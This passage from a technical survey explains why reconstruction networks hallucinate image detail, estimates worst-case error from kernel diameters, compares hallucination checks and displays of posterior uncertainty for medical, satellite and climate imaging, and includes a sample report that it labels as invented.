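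The diameter of the set of signals that could have produced a measurement y is the largest distance between any two of them. The worst-case kernel ("kernel" is another name for the null space) size is the largest such diameter over all possible measurements.

In the 2×2 example, the two patterns differ by (20, −20; 20, −20), so the distance between them is √(4 × 20²) = 40. For any single answer a, the triangle inequality gives

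‖a − x‖ + ‖a − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ = 40

so a is at least 20 away from one of the patterns. The flat block is exactly 20 from both, while the bright-left block is 0 from one and 40 from the other. In general, no program can have a worst-case error below half the worst-case kernel size, whatever its design or training.

Noise enlarges the feasible set. Iagaru and colleagues assume that the noise is smaller than a limit ε, so two signals can share a measurement if their noise-free measurements are less than 2ε apart. With a limit of 1.5, a reading of 11 could come from a block with a mean of 10 or 12. If the pattern (24, 0; 24, 0) also occurs in the scenes, the diameter rises to about 44, which is the distance between that pattern and the bright-right block. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the diameter depends on the cutoff you choose.

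The diameter measures how wrong an answer could be, regardless of how likely that error is. If only one block in a million were bright on the right, a posterior sampler would almost never show that pattern, but the diameter would still be 40.

### When a program must invent detail

*The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reconstruction program can hallucinate because it is too accurate on one image. Suppose a program always reconstructs the bright-left block perfectly from a reading of 10. When a block that is bright on the right gives the same reading, the program must return the bright-left block again, which transfers detail from one image to another.

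Gottschling and colleagues also show that a program that does too well on two or more images can either hallucinate or become unstable. Suppose a bright-left block gives a reading of 10 and a bright-right block gives 10.01. A program that gets both right must change its output by 40 when the reading changes by 0.01, so a tiny amount of noise can switch the answer. They report that when a program has such failures, they are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them. Training rewards accuracy on particular images even when the measurement does not justify it. The results also apply to ill-conditioned operators.

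Iagaru and colleagues extend this work to nonlinear forward operators and give conditions that a computer can check. Let x be the true signal and x + d another realistic signal, where d is the false detail. A program hallucinates d at a threshold η if, over some set of noise values, all its outputs are within η of x + d and at least one is η or more away from x. For at least one of those noise values, x + d must also be among the outputs. If a program outputs "bright left" when the truth is bright right, its output is 0 from the false pattern and 40 from the true one, so it meets the definition for every threshold up to 40.

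They prove the following for programs whose outputs are always realistic and fit the measurement to within the noise:

- The instrument must barely register the false detail. Noise-free measurements with and without it can differ by at most 2ε.
- The detail can be no larger than the diameter of the feasible set, and therefore no larger than the worst-case kernel size.
- If the program returns one answer, or several within η of each other, there is some true signal for which it hallucinates. This holds for every η below half the diameter.

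In the four-pixel example, the last theorem does not apply in two cases. The first is when a program returns the flat block, because the block is unrealistic, but the error is still 20. The second is when a program returns both patterns, because they are 40 apart, which is too far for the theorem, and one of them is correct. The limit applies only to programs that give one answer or several similar ones, although Iagaru and colleagues describe it as independent of the method.

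A program that is too stable also hallucinates, even if its outputs do not fit the data. If its answer hardly changes when the measurement changes by less than the noise, it gives nearly the same answer for very different signals whose measurements are that close. Adding noise to the training inputs, a common way to make networks more stable, therefore does not protect against hallucinations.

You can also test a suspicious output without knowing the true image, by simulating noisy measurements of the output and running the program on them. Suppose the program reproduces the output to within η each time, and exactly at least once. If another realistic image at least 2η away could have produced the same measurements, the program would hallucinate whenever that other image was the true one. So the program's ability to reproduce its own output is no evidence that the output was right.

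### Estimating the diameter from stored images

Nobody can list every realistic signal, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a collection of examples:

1. Simulate the measurement of every image in the collection.
2. Keep the images whose simulated measurements are within ε of the actual one.
3. Calculate the distance between each pair of these images.
4. Take the largest distance as the estimated diameter. Half of it is a lower limit on any program's worst-case error.

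An expert can then look at the two most distant images and judge whether the difference matters. A small lesion hardly changes the average error over a whole scan, so Iagaru and colleagues usually measure the distance between images only within a region of interest.

If every stored image is realistic, the estimate can never be too high, and it approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, as long as the sampling reaches every part of the realistic set. With few matches, it can be far too low. For example, if nine blocks in ten are bright on the left, ten stored blocks with a mean of 10 will all be bright on the same side about 35% of the time, giving an estimated diameter of 0 instead of 40. If no stored image matches, the method gives no answer. Stored images that could not occur in the intended use can make the estimate too high.

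In the first experiment, Iagaru and colleagues reduced handwritten digits from 28×28 pixels to 12×12. They trained the same network at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, leaving out the digits 1, 3 and 4. The closest low-resolution digits were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so the added noise could make some of them indistinguishable. On the first 100 test images, the noise-free network produced no hallucinations, even for digits left out of training. With more noise, the worst-case kernel size grew and hallucinations became more common.

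In one case, the network trained at the highest noise level turned a 4 into a 9. Where the two digits differed, the false 9 was 0.90 per pixel from the truth, compared with 0.37 for a correctly restored digit. Given 50 noisy measurements of the false 9, the network returned a 9 each time.

Without noise, the estimated kernel size was zero, because no two digits in the collection had identical low-resolution versions. This is only weak evidence that the problem has a unique answer, because exact matches are rare in any finite collection, even when the null space is large. Here, at least 640 of the 784 directions were unmeasured. The network's accuracy on unseen digits is better evidence that these particular images are easy to recover.

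The satellite experiment enlarged Sentinel-2 images fourfold, from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. With only 179 pairs of images, matches between whole images were very unlikely, so Iagaru and colleagues cut them into more than 160,000 patches of 16×16 pixels, each with a 4×4 low-resolution version. They compared a diffusion model's first output for each patch with the two most distant matching patches. The larger of the two errors was often close to half the distance between those patches, the smallest value possible. The model's output was therefore often near the midpoint between them, much like the flat block, rather than sharply detailed.

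Cutting up the images also removes each patch's surroundings. For a patch in the middle of a forest, the search returned farmland as a possible explanation, which the surrounding landscape makes unlikely. Ignoring the surroundings makes the diameter too large, while the limited number of examples makes it too small. The experiment does not show which effect is stronger.

For MRI, the search covered more than 16,500 brain slices and found no two whose simulated measurements were close enough for noise to plausibly explain the difference.

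### Replacing a doubtful detail

When a collection contains no matching images, you can construct one. For a linear forward operator, Iagaru and colleagues suggest this procedure for a reconstruction z:

1. Check that z fits the measurement.
2. Choose an alternative for the region in doubt, such as a cyst from another scan, or plain background to remove something.
3. Subtract z from the alternative in that region and keep only the null-space part of the difference.
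4. Add this part to z and blend the edges.

If the result looks realistic and shows something different, the measurement cannot distinguish it from z, so z can't be trusted on that point. If the alternative has disappeared or become distorted, the measurement contains evidence against it.

Suppose z is the bright-left block, (20, 0; 20, 0). Changing it to the bright-right block means adding (−20, 20; −20, 20), which is already in the null space. The result, (0, 20; 0, 20), is realistic, so the position of the bright column is uncertain. Changing z to (24, 0; 24, 0) means adding (4, 0; 4, 0). Subtracting the mean of this change leaves (2, −2; 2, −2), and adding that to z gives (22, −2; 22, −2). No such pattern occurs in the scenes, so the reading rules out the brighter alternative.

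Iagaru and colleagues tried this on brain scans at eightfold acceleration, using a U-Net, a standard network. They added blood vessels to one scan, removed them from another, replaced a ventricle in a third and added a pineal cyst to a fourth. All four altered scans looked realistic, but the network's reconstructions from their measurements did not show the changes, so it would have missed that cyst in a real patient. When noise was added in a test of a missed anomaly, the network's outputs stayed about 94 times closer to its first, wrong answer than that answer was to the true scan.

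The instrument recorded much of a pasted mass, and the part it could not record (the null-space part) looked quite unlike the original. A program that fits the data therefore could not have invented the mass in its original form. It was unclear whether the distorted version could still pass as realistic.

To compare errors with the theoretical limits, they replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that met their checks. The network's error rarely fell to half the distance between the original and altered scans, but it was of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the full distance because each estimated feasible set contained only two images. They also simulated only one receiver coil. Clinical scanners have several, which should make fewer details interchangeable.

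On satellite images, the procedure could change the apparent condition of some buildings without affecting the measurement. But when the team tried to remove a group of houses, the houses only blurred, so the measurement supported their existence.

The result applies only to the alternative you tried, so an expert who rules out a cyst has not ruled out a swollen vessel in the same place. Someone also has to judge whether the altered image is realistic, and Iagaru and colleagues know of no general method with guarantees for recognising unrealistic outputs.

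### Checking a delivered image

Several other checks estimate how much false detail a program has produced. All need true images, either to compare with each output or to calibrate the check in advance, so they are mainly useful for evaluating a program before anyone relies on it.

| Check | Input | Need for true images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space error map | Reconstruction and forward operator | One for each reconstruction | A map of errors in the unmeasured part |
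| Scanned Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) | Reconstruction, plus known hallucinations for tuning | One for each reconstruction | Boxes around suspect patches |
| CHEM | Outputs of any reconstruction model | For calibration | Hallucination levels for image features |
| Hallucination Score | Low-resolution image and reconstruction | One for each reconstruction | A rating from 1 to 5 with an explanation |

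**Null-space error maps.** Bhadra and colleagues divide the error into a measured and an unmeasured part:

x̂ − x = A⁺A(x̂ − x) + (I − A⁺A)(x̂ − x)

If the truth is (0, 20; 0, 20) and the output is (24, 0; 24, 0), the error is (24, −20; 24, −20). The measured part of this error is 2 in every pixel, which a consistency check would detect. The unmeasured part, (22, −22; 22, −22), is the false detail. For ill-conditioned problems, a truncated pseudoinverse makes this split by treating very weakly recorded directions as unmeasured.

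A large value on the map can also mean that the program left out real detail rather than inventing it. The flat block, which leaves out the columns, also has a null-space error of 10 in every pixel. Kc and colleagues note that developers may not have the scanner's full matrix, that decomposing it can require too much memory, and that there is no general rule for how large an error must be to count as a hallucination.

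**Scanned Fourier ring correlation.** Kc and colleagues designed sFRC to work without that matrix. It compares small patches of the reconstruction with the same patches of a fully sampled reference, one band of spatial frequencies at a time. For each ring q in the Fourier transform, the correlation is

FRC(q) = Σ f̂₁ f̂₂* / √(Σ|f̂₁|² × Σ|f̂₂|²)

where f̂₁ and f̂₂ are the transforms of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate and the sums run over the ring. Coarse features nearly always agree, while the finest ones differ because of noise. The method finds the frequency at which the correlation falls below a threshold, such as 0.5, and flags the patch if this happens too early. Hallucinations that experts have already marked determine what counts as too early.

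The main test used a network that enlarged CT scans fourfold and was trained on scans processed with a smooth filter. Of 12,032 test patches, sFRC flagged 451 (3.7%) when the scans were processed with the smooth filter and 787 (6.5%) when the same scans were processed with a sharper one. Kc and colleagues interpret the increase as a drop in performance on unfamiliar data. But a second network, which they describe as trained on sharp scans, also had more flagged patches in the sharp set (901) than in the smooth one (502), so some of the increase probably comes from the sharp images themselves.

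Flagged patches are candidates for an expert to check, so these percentages are not confirmed hallucination rates. The method also missed several visible hallucinations, although it flagged the same regions in neighbouring slices. Patches of 96×96 pixels or more hid small errors among correct detail, while patches of 32×32 or less usually caused more false alarms. The CT test images all came from one patient, who also supplied the five images used for tuning, so the threshold may work less well for other patients.

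The CHEM metric uses conformal calibration to assess the level of hallucination in an image's wavelet and shearlet representations, which describe the image as features of different sizes, positions and directions. The paper *CHEM* tests the metric on astronomical images with three kinds of network.

The four-pixel block shows why features can be more informative than pixels. A simple wavelet representation replaces the four pixel values with an overall level and the left–right, top–bottom and diagonal differences. The bright-left and bright-right blocks differ only in the left–right number, which is 20 for one and −20 for the other, so all the uncertainty is in one number instead of four. The conformal guarantee still holds only on average, so the metric could miss most false detail in a rare type of galaxy.

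**A language model as judge.** *Hallucination Score* gives GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, the low-resolution input, the enlarged output and the true image. The model rates the output from 1 (severe changes) to 5 (few or none). In a study with 276 enlarged photographs and 11 human raters, its ratings differed from the human average about as much as an individual rater's did.

Standard image measures agreed only weakly with the model's ratings. On a test set of about 3,000 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.25 for squared error and 0.17 for LPIPS. The best measure tested reached 0.35 using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

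The score can flag garbled text or a distorted face, but it does not measure scientific accuracy. A false texture can get a good rating if it looks natural, and so might a false lesion. The study tested the model on photographs, not medical scans. A different language model would need its own comparison with human raters.

### Tests with planted errors

You need images with hallucinations in known places to measure how well a check works. Kim and colleagues make them by modifying diffusion posterior sampling (DPS). Their program plants detail that contradicts the data by steering selected patches away from the measurement, and detail that fits the data by pushing those patches away from the true image while keeping the image consistent with the measurement.

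They applied this to 1,450 slices of brain MRI, producing a normal reconstruction and one with each type of error for each slice, 4,350 images in all. In the altered patches, the squared mismatch with the measurement was 0.039 for contradictory detail, compared with 0.006 for normal reconstructions and 0.003 for detail designed to fit. Two experts identified altered images with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The method works poorly in smooth regions, where the diffusion model tends to remove the planted detail.

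Kim and colleagues used the images to test common quality scores and a new one, SHAFE. SHAFE compares patches of the output and the true image using features from a pretrained network, then gives the worst patches more weight. If one patch in 100 has a feature difference of 0.5 and the others match perfectly, the plain average is 0.005, but SHAFE's weighting can raise the score to about 0.3, depending on its settings.

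They also trained a detector that receives only the output and the measurement, so it can work without the true image. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a check ranks a randomly chosen image with hallucinations as more suspicious than one without. The last column uses 300 hand-labelled outputs of real restoration networks.

| Check | Planted detail contradicts the measurement | Planted detail fits the measurement | Real outputs |
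|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Multi-scale structural similarity | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Detector without the true image | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

PSNR and LPIPS performed about as well as guessing for both types of planted detail. Multi-scale structural similarity was worse than guessing when the planted detail fitted the measurement, because it usually gave the altered image the better score. SHAFE did much better, but it needs the true image.

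The detector scored 0.77 on detail that fits the measurement, even though the measurement cannot test such detail. It may have learned which structures are unlikely in a brain, or it may recognise traces of the planting process, which would not help with other programs. Reliance on such traces could partly explain its lower score on real outputs, although human labels are also unreliable. No detector can do better than guess when the false detail is as probable as the truth, as with the bright-left and bright-right blocks.

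## Presenting the range to a scientist

When a measurement can't show whether a detail is real, a scientist needs to see the alternatives and how much they would change the result. The usual display is a map that colours each pixel by the standard deviation of its value across posterior samples. *Dual Flow* (2026), for example, illustrates a new sampler with a map calculated from six reconstructions of a face with a missing rectangle. With six samples, each standard deviation has a random error of about 30%, even for a Gaussian posterior.

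More samples would reduce that error, but the map would still treat each pixel separately. *Bayesian PINNs for uncertainty-aware inverse problems (BPINN-IP)* (2026) explains that the covariance matrix, which describes how pixels vary together, is so large that researchers often keep only its diagonal, the pixelwise variances. For one channel of a 256×256 image, the full matrix has more than four billion entries.

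### What a pixelwise map leaves out

In the original four-pixel example, with a reading of 10 and even odds, the map shows a standard deviation of 10 in every pixel. It doesn't show that only two of the 16 combinations of 0 and 20 occur, or that the pixels always add up to 40.

To find the uncertainty of a weighted sum of pixels, you need their covariances:

Var(Σ cᵢxᵢ) = Σ cᵢ² Var(xᵢ) + 2 Σ_{i<j} cᵢcⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

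A map gives only the first term. For the total, that term is 400, which alone would give a standard deviation of 20, but the covariances contribute −400, so the true variance is zero. For the difference between the column means, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of 10, but the true standard deviation is 20. Someone who treats the pixels as independent would therefore overstate the uncertainty in the total and understate it in the difference.

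Nehme, Yair and Michaeli (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components*, give the example of an object's edge in an enlarged image, where the pixels along the edge are uncertain because the whole edge could be slightly to one side. A map of per-pixel variance would show the same band of high variance if each row had its own independent error, but the uncertainty in the object's area would be different. Suppose the edge spans 100 rows and its position in each row has a standard deviation of one pixel. The area then has a standard deviation of 100 pixels if the rows shift together, but only 10 if they shift independently.

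A map also can't distinguish a pixel that must be 0 or 20 from one that is probably close to 10, but displays that show whole images can. The table shows what several displays would contain for the four-pixel block with a reading of 11, where the odds are nine to one in favor of bright left.

| Display | Content for a reading of 11 |
|---|---|
| Pixelwise map | A standard deviation of 6.6 in every pixel |
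| Two random samples | Two bright-left blocks 81% of the time, one of each pattern 18% of the time |
| First principal component | The average, (19.8, 2.2; 19.8, 2.2), and one slider that moves brightness between the columns |
| Tree with two branches | (22, 0; 22, 0) at 90% and (0, 22; 0, 22) at 10% |
| Two images chosen for diversity | Both patterns, without their probabilities |

Random samples are the simplest of these to produce, but they need checking against the measurement before anyone compares them. Variety among samples that contradict the data can mislead, so *FlowLPS* (2025) reports the share of samples that fit the measurement alongside their diversity. It excludes one competing method from the diversity comparison because so few of that method's samples were valid.

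You can also work out which differences the instrument could have detected. For CT scans, *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026) splits each sample's deviation from the mean into a part the scanner can measure and a part it can barely measure.

### Principal components

The principal components of a posterior are the directions in which whole images vary most. They are the eigenvectors of the posterior covariance matrix,

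C = E[(X − m)(X − m)ᵀ | y]

where m is the posterior mean, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. For a reading of 10, the component w = (½, −½; ½, −½) has a variance of 400 and the other three have none. Adding 20w to the flat block gives the bright-left pattern, and subtracting it gives the bright-right one. A slider along w therefore shows that the columns change together while the total stays fixed.

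Belhasin, Romano and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems*, calculate the components from posterior samples and put a calibrated interval along each one. They measure the size of the resulting region by the geometric mean of the interval lengths. For 8×8 colour patches in super-resolution, the region was about a tenth of the size of the one from pixelwise intervals. But a geometric mean, like entropy power, can be small because many directions are nearly fixed, so this result doesn't mean that the interval for any particular quantity is ten times shorter.

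Drawing enough samples can be slow, so Nehme, Yair and Michaeli train a network to predict the components directly. For the first component, the training loss is

−Σᵢ (w(yᵢ)ᵀeᵢ)², with eᵢ = xᵢ − m(yᵢ) and ‖w‖ = 1

This rewards a direction w that lines up with the actual error e. Like a paired generator, the network has to learn which directions the errors share across similar measurements. The program makes each later component perpendicular to the earlier ones and keeps its training from altering them. Processing a new image then takes one pass through the network, while the diffusion methods in the comparison take 2,000 to 457,000 passes to produce 100 samples.

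The components were most useful when the uncertainty was limited to a small area. In tests on faces, five components accounted for roughly 30% of the squared error when the mouth was missing, but only about 2% for noisy eightfold super-resolution. The directions the network found were also usually nearly perpendicular to those calculated from the samplers. Nehme and colleagues attribute this to many directions having nearly equal variance, which makes the choice of the first five almost arbitrary. For large enlargements, a few sliders would therefore leave out nearly all of the uncertainty, and two programs could offer completely different sliders.

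A slider can also pass through images that never occur. The flat block, for example, is halfway between the two four-pixel patterns. A plot of the distribution along the component would show this as two spikes with nothing between them. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) calculates such distributions from an already trained denoising network. *Uncertainty Visualization via Low-Dimensional Posterior Projections* (2023) shows the posterior's shape over two or three components, but describes its approach as impractical for severely ill-posed problems, which need many more components.

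The original component network also works for only one kind of degradation. *InvFusion* (2025) gives the network the forward operator as an input, so one model can handle many kinds. It demonstrates this on images with a single missing area, where a few components already work relatively well.

### Trees of alternatives

*Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees* (Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2024) arranges the alternatives in a tree instead of using sliders. The root is the posterior mean, the branches divide the possible images into groups, and each node shows the average and probability of its group. A scientist who suspects a particular answer can follow one path down the tree instead of inspecting hundreds of samples.

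The network outputs only the images at the ends of the branches, called leaves, and their probabilities α. The program builds every other node from its children:

x_parent = Σ αₖxₖ / Σ αₖ and α_parent = Σ αₖ

During training, the program compares the true image with the root, then with the root's children, and continues from the nearest child until it reaches a leaf. At each level, the squared error of the nearest child adds to the loss, so each node moves towards the average of the true images that reach it. The network learns the probabilities without labels for them, because the weighted average of the leaves has to match the posterior mean.

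A child that starts out badly may never be the nearest and so never improve, leaving an implausible image in the tree. To prevent this "hypothesis collapse", the program trains all the children at first and gradually restricts training to the nearest one.

The leaves are still averages, so they can be blurred. Because the number of branches is fixed in advance, the tree can also show separate alternatives where there are none. For example, if a quantity has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a tree with two branches shows −0.8 and 0.8 at 50% each, although the most probable value is 0.

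The right number of branches also depends on how you measure difference. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) addresses the same choice when summarising different ways of grouping data into clusters. It adds representatives until another brings little improvement. In one example, this gave three representatives under one distance measure, with weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, but only two under another.

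### Sets chosen for diversity

Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration* that a few random samples often look alike. When a diffusion model filled in the eye region of a face 100 times, only two results had glasses, so five random samples would have about a 90% chance of showing no glasses.

The method draws 100 samples and describes each by features such as smile and hair colour. It starts a set with one random sample, then repeatedly adds the sample farthest from those already in the set until there are five. In studies on 50 faces per task, crowd workers judged these sets the most diverse of those compared. The sets also contained a close match to a further random sample about 60% of the time. The rate was similar for sets of five random samples, so the added variety only slightly reduced coverage of the common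 answers.

To avoid drawing 100 samples, the program can generate all five images together and push each one away from its nearest neighbour at every step:

x̂ᵢ ← x̂ᵢ + η (t/T)(x̂ᵢ − x̂_nearest)

Here x̂ᵢ is the current clean estimate of image i, η sets the strength of the push, and t/T falls from 1 to 0 during the run. The push between two images stops once they are far enough apart. Crowd workers picked the guided set as more diverse about 70% of the time for super-resolution and 60% for filling in missing regions.

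*Wildfire Spread Scenarios* (2026) uses a different shortcut for maps of where a fire might spread. It makes a rough one-step preview from each of many random starting points, groups the previews and completes only one run per group. This leaves the sampling steps unchanged. But one-step previews made from pure noise tend to be close to the average, so the method relies on small differences between them to predict the final outcomes.

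A set of images chosen for diversity does not show how probable each one is. If one of the five faces on display has glasses, a viewer could easily think the chance of glasses is 20%, when only 2 of the 100 original samples have them. To correct this, you can assign each sample to the most similar image on display and print the shares next to the images. These shares are still imprecise, since 2 cases in 100 are compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. If the program pushed the images apart during generation, you need a separate batch of ordinary samples to estimate the shares.

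Choosing the farthest samples also tends to select the sampler's worst failures, because a failed reconstruction usually looks unlike the rest. Samples that contradict the measurement should therefore be removed before the selection starts.

### Measuring every sample

A scientist often needs a number, such as a tumour's volume or a count of cells. You can calculate it on every posterior sample and report the distribution. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) draws 20 reconstructions of an accelerated scan, outlines the structure of interest in each one with a segmentation network, and calculates its volume. If the sampler is correct, then about 90% of the time the range of those 20 volumes contains the volume that the fully sampled scan would give. Wen and colleagues describe similar work on measuring fat, and their conformal method can adjust such intervals using held-out scans.

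Every sample has to go through the whole measurement procedure, including any threshold, outline or classification. Measuring the posterior mean instead gives T(E[X | y]), where T is the procedure. This generally differs from E[T(X) | y], the average of the separate measurements. The two agree for totals and other linear quantities, but usually not for counts, areas or widths.

In the four-pixel example, both possible blocks have exactly two pixels brighter than 5, and those two are also brighter than 15. The correct count is therefore certain to be two at either threshold, but the flat average gives four at a threshold of 5 and zero at 15. *Predicting 3D structure by latent posterior sampling* (2026) shows a similar effect with colour. When the input records only depth, the samples have many different colours, and their average has an intermediate colour that scores a higher PSNR but hides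 the alternatives.

A single summary of the distribution can also mislead. Suppose 30 of 200 samples contain no lesion and the other 170 contain one with an area between 40 and 60 mm², averaging 50. A scientist given only the overall average, 42.5 mm², can't tell that there may be no lesion, or how large it is likely to be if there is one. A clearer report would give a 15% chance of no lesion and, if there is one, an area of 40 to 60 mm².

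### Reporting only local averages

All these displays rely on a prior for the detail that the instrument missed. In the late 1960s, the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert developed a method that avoids this. It reports local averages that the data determine, with the width and error of each, and omits finer detail.

For a linear instrument, you choose a set of weights q for each location and add up the weighted readings:

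û = qᵀy = qᵀAx + qᵀn

The vector Aᵀq, called the averaging kernel, gives each fine pixel's weight in the estimate. If its entries add up to one, the estimate is a weighted average of the true signal, plus noise. Changing the signal by a vector in the null space of A does not affect the estimate.

The weights minimise

width of the kernel + λ × qᵀΣq

where Σ is the noise covariance, qᵀΣq is the variance of the estimate, and λ sets the balance. As *Source Reconstruction as an Inverse Problem* explains, this lets the user trade resolution against stability. For example, suppose one reading averages fine pixels 1 to 3 and another averages pixels 1 and 2, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The first reading gives the average of three pixels with an error of 0.5. Three times the first reading minus twice the second gives pixel 3 alone, but with an error of 1.8.

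A single reading of the four-pixel block doesn't allow such a choice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the report would give the block's average as 10 ± 0.5 and nothing about the columns.

The original method repeats a matrix calculation, which can be large, for each location. Pijpers's *Inversions in astronomy and the SOLA method* describes a faster version, first developed for studying the inside of the Sun. The user chooses a target shape for the averaging kernel, and the program finds the weights that produce the closest match. The method also gives good advance estimates of the error and the achievable resolution.

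Zaroli (2016) adapted this approach to seismic images of the whole Earth. To make the results easier to read, Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024) fitted a three-dimensional Gaussian to each averaging kernel and reported its length in different directions. Hammer and Finlay (2019) used satellite data to map local averages of the magnetic field at the boundary of the Earth's core, together with their resolution and variance.

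*Emerging Directions in Geophysical Inversion* (2021) credits the local-averaging method with an "inherent honesty" because it concentrates on what the data can constrain, but notes that the results usually can't be used to start further simulations and that each value has to be interpreted with its own averaging kernel. In particle physics, *Tackling inverse problems for PDFs from lattice QCD* (2026) reports that the kernels are often too broad to show sharp peaks. The method also relies on a correct forward operator and noise level, and it can't count features narrower than its kernels. A scientist who needs such a count can at least use the local averages to see which part of the answer does not depend on training images.

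### Do uncertainty displays change decisions?

The test closest to image reconstruction is in *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues, 2026). Their program predicts what a breast MRI would look like after an injection of contrast agent, so that some patients might avoid the injection. Four radiologists assessed 40 cases each, using the predicted images and a pixelwise map from ten runs of the program.

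The map raised the radiologists' confidence in 32% of assessments and lowered it in 17%. When it lowered their confidence, they asked for a real injection 88% of the time. It lowered confidence more often than it raised it in difficult cases (41% against 14%), but less often in easy ones (11% against 39%).

These figures suggest that the map affected decisions in a sensible direction, but they come from the radiologists' own reports and don't show that the decisions improved. Agreement between readers about the map's effect was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.02 to 0.10. Readers also found cases where the map showed high confidence but the image was clinically wrong. This may be partly because the program's runs keep the anatomy fixed and vary mainly in contrast, so a map made from them can show little uncertainty about a tumour's extent.

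In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) studied a related task. Four oncologists corrected computer-drawn outlines of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients, first without an uncertainty map and then, at least four weeks later, with one. With the map, three of them were 14% to 33% faster, saving about one to two minutes per patient, while the fourth reported no change. The oncologists also changed 50% fewer voxels in the areas of lowest uncertainty when they had the map.

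All four worked without the map first, so practice could explain some of the time saved. Fewer edits are an improvement only if the outlines in those areas were correct. According to the feedback, inexperienced doctors might also hesitate to correct anything outside the coloured areas.

Showing an uncertainty score does not stop experts from accepting wrong answers. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. Some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, which may have misled the experts.

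*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that experts were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty (p = 0.011), although earlier studies in other fields had found the opposite. Lower confidence may be appropriate when the forecast is unreliable, so this result doesn't show that showing the uncertainty did harm.

None of these four studies compares a pixelwise map with samples, components or trees. The reason to use the latter three is therefore the information they preserve, as there is no evidence yet that they lead experts to better decisions.

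### A sample report

The following report is invented, including the pond and every number. It describes a fourfold enlargement of a satellite image.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Area of open water in one farm pond on 3 June 2026 |
| Measurement | One cloud-free image with 10-metre pixels and a noise standard deviation of 0.002 in reflectance |
| Forward operator | Gaussian blur 12 metres wide at half its height, then averaging over each pixel |
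| Training data | 24,000 aerial photographs of farmland in two regions, taken between April and September |
| Reconstruction | 199 posterior samples with 2.5-metre pixels, all consistent with the measurement and its noise |
| Estimate | 1,840 m², the median of the areas measured separately on each sample |
| 90% interval | 1,650 to 2,040 m² |
| Exact meaning | On average over calibration sets and new ponds from the same population, at least 90% of intervals made this way contain the surveyed area. This is not a 90% guarantee for this particular pond. |
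| Calibration set | Satellite images of 299 surveyed ponds, one per farm, with no overlap with the training data. Calibration added 60 m² to each end of the sampler's own interval, 1,710 to 1,980 m². |
| Observed coverage | 362 of 400 further ponds (90.5%, standard error 1.5 percentage points): 66 of 80 ponds smaller than 1,000 m² (82.5%) and 296 of 320 larger ones (92.5%). The average interval was 410 m² long. |
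| Alternatives | 155 samples (78%) show one pond, and 44 (22%) show two ponds with a narrow bank between them. Among 50 test ponds where 15% to 30% of samples showed a bank, 13 (26%) had one. |
| Local average without a learned prior | Near-infrared reflectance of 0.031 ± 0.002 (one standard error) at the pond's centre, averaged over an area about 14 metres wide |
| Known exclusions | Ice, floating plants, other regions and other satellites. The samples can't show banks narrower than 2.5 metres. The interval applies only to the total area, not to the shoreline or any other detail in the images. |

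## A worked case: fine-scale weather and climate fields

The interval for the pond depends on a known forward operator, and climate scientists who need local detail often don't have one. Global climate models take too much computation to run on fine grids for long periods, so many divide the atmosphere into cells 100 to 300 km wide. Downscaling programs supply the finer detail. *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution* (Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns coarse fields of 48×96 values into fine ones of 720×1440, so it has to produce 225 fine values for each coarse one.

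### Why coarse climate output is not a shrunken truth

If you average a true temperature field over large cells, the coarse values are correct by construction. A coarse climate model instead calculates its own weather, with simplified clouds and mountains, and there may be no true fine field whose average equals its output. If x is a realistic fine field with the same large-scale weather, a better description of the output is

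y = Ax + b

where b is the model's own error, which varies with place, season and weather. A program that fits y exactly copies b into every sample. If the model is 1 K too warm over a region, every sample is 1 K too warm there on average, and the spread doesn't show it, just as with a wrong forward operator in a camera.

Guan and colleagues downscaled LUCIE, a neural network that imitates the atmosphere at about 300 km resolution. LUCIE was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. LUCIE makes the air near the surface too warm over land, puts the northern jet stream too close to the pole and produces too little rain.

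Averaging a finer simulation doesn't reproduce the coarse one. *EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) compared global models with regional models, which simulate a smaller area in more detail and take their boundary conditions from a global model. Even after the regional fields were averaged to a similar grid, the two differed greatly for some variables and days. Two days with similar rain in the global model could have quite different rain in the regional one. The coarse field is therefore uncertain too, and a sampler that treats it as exact leaves this uncertainty out.

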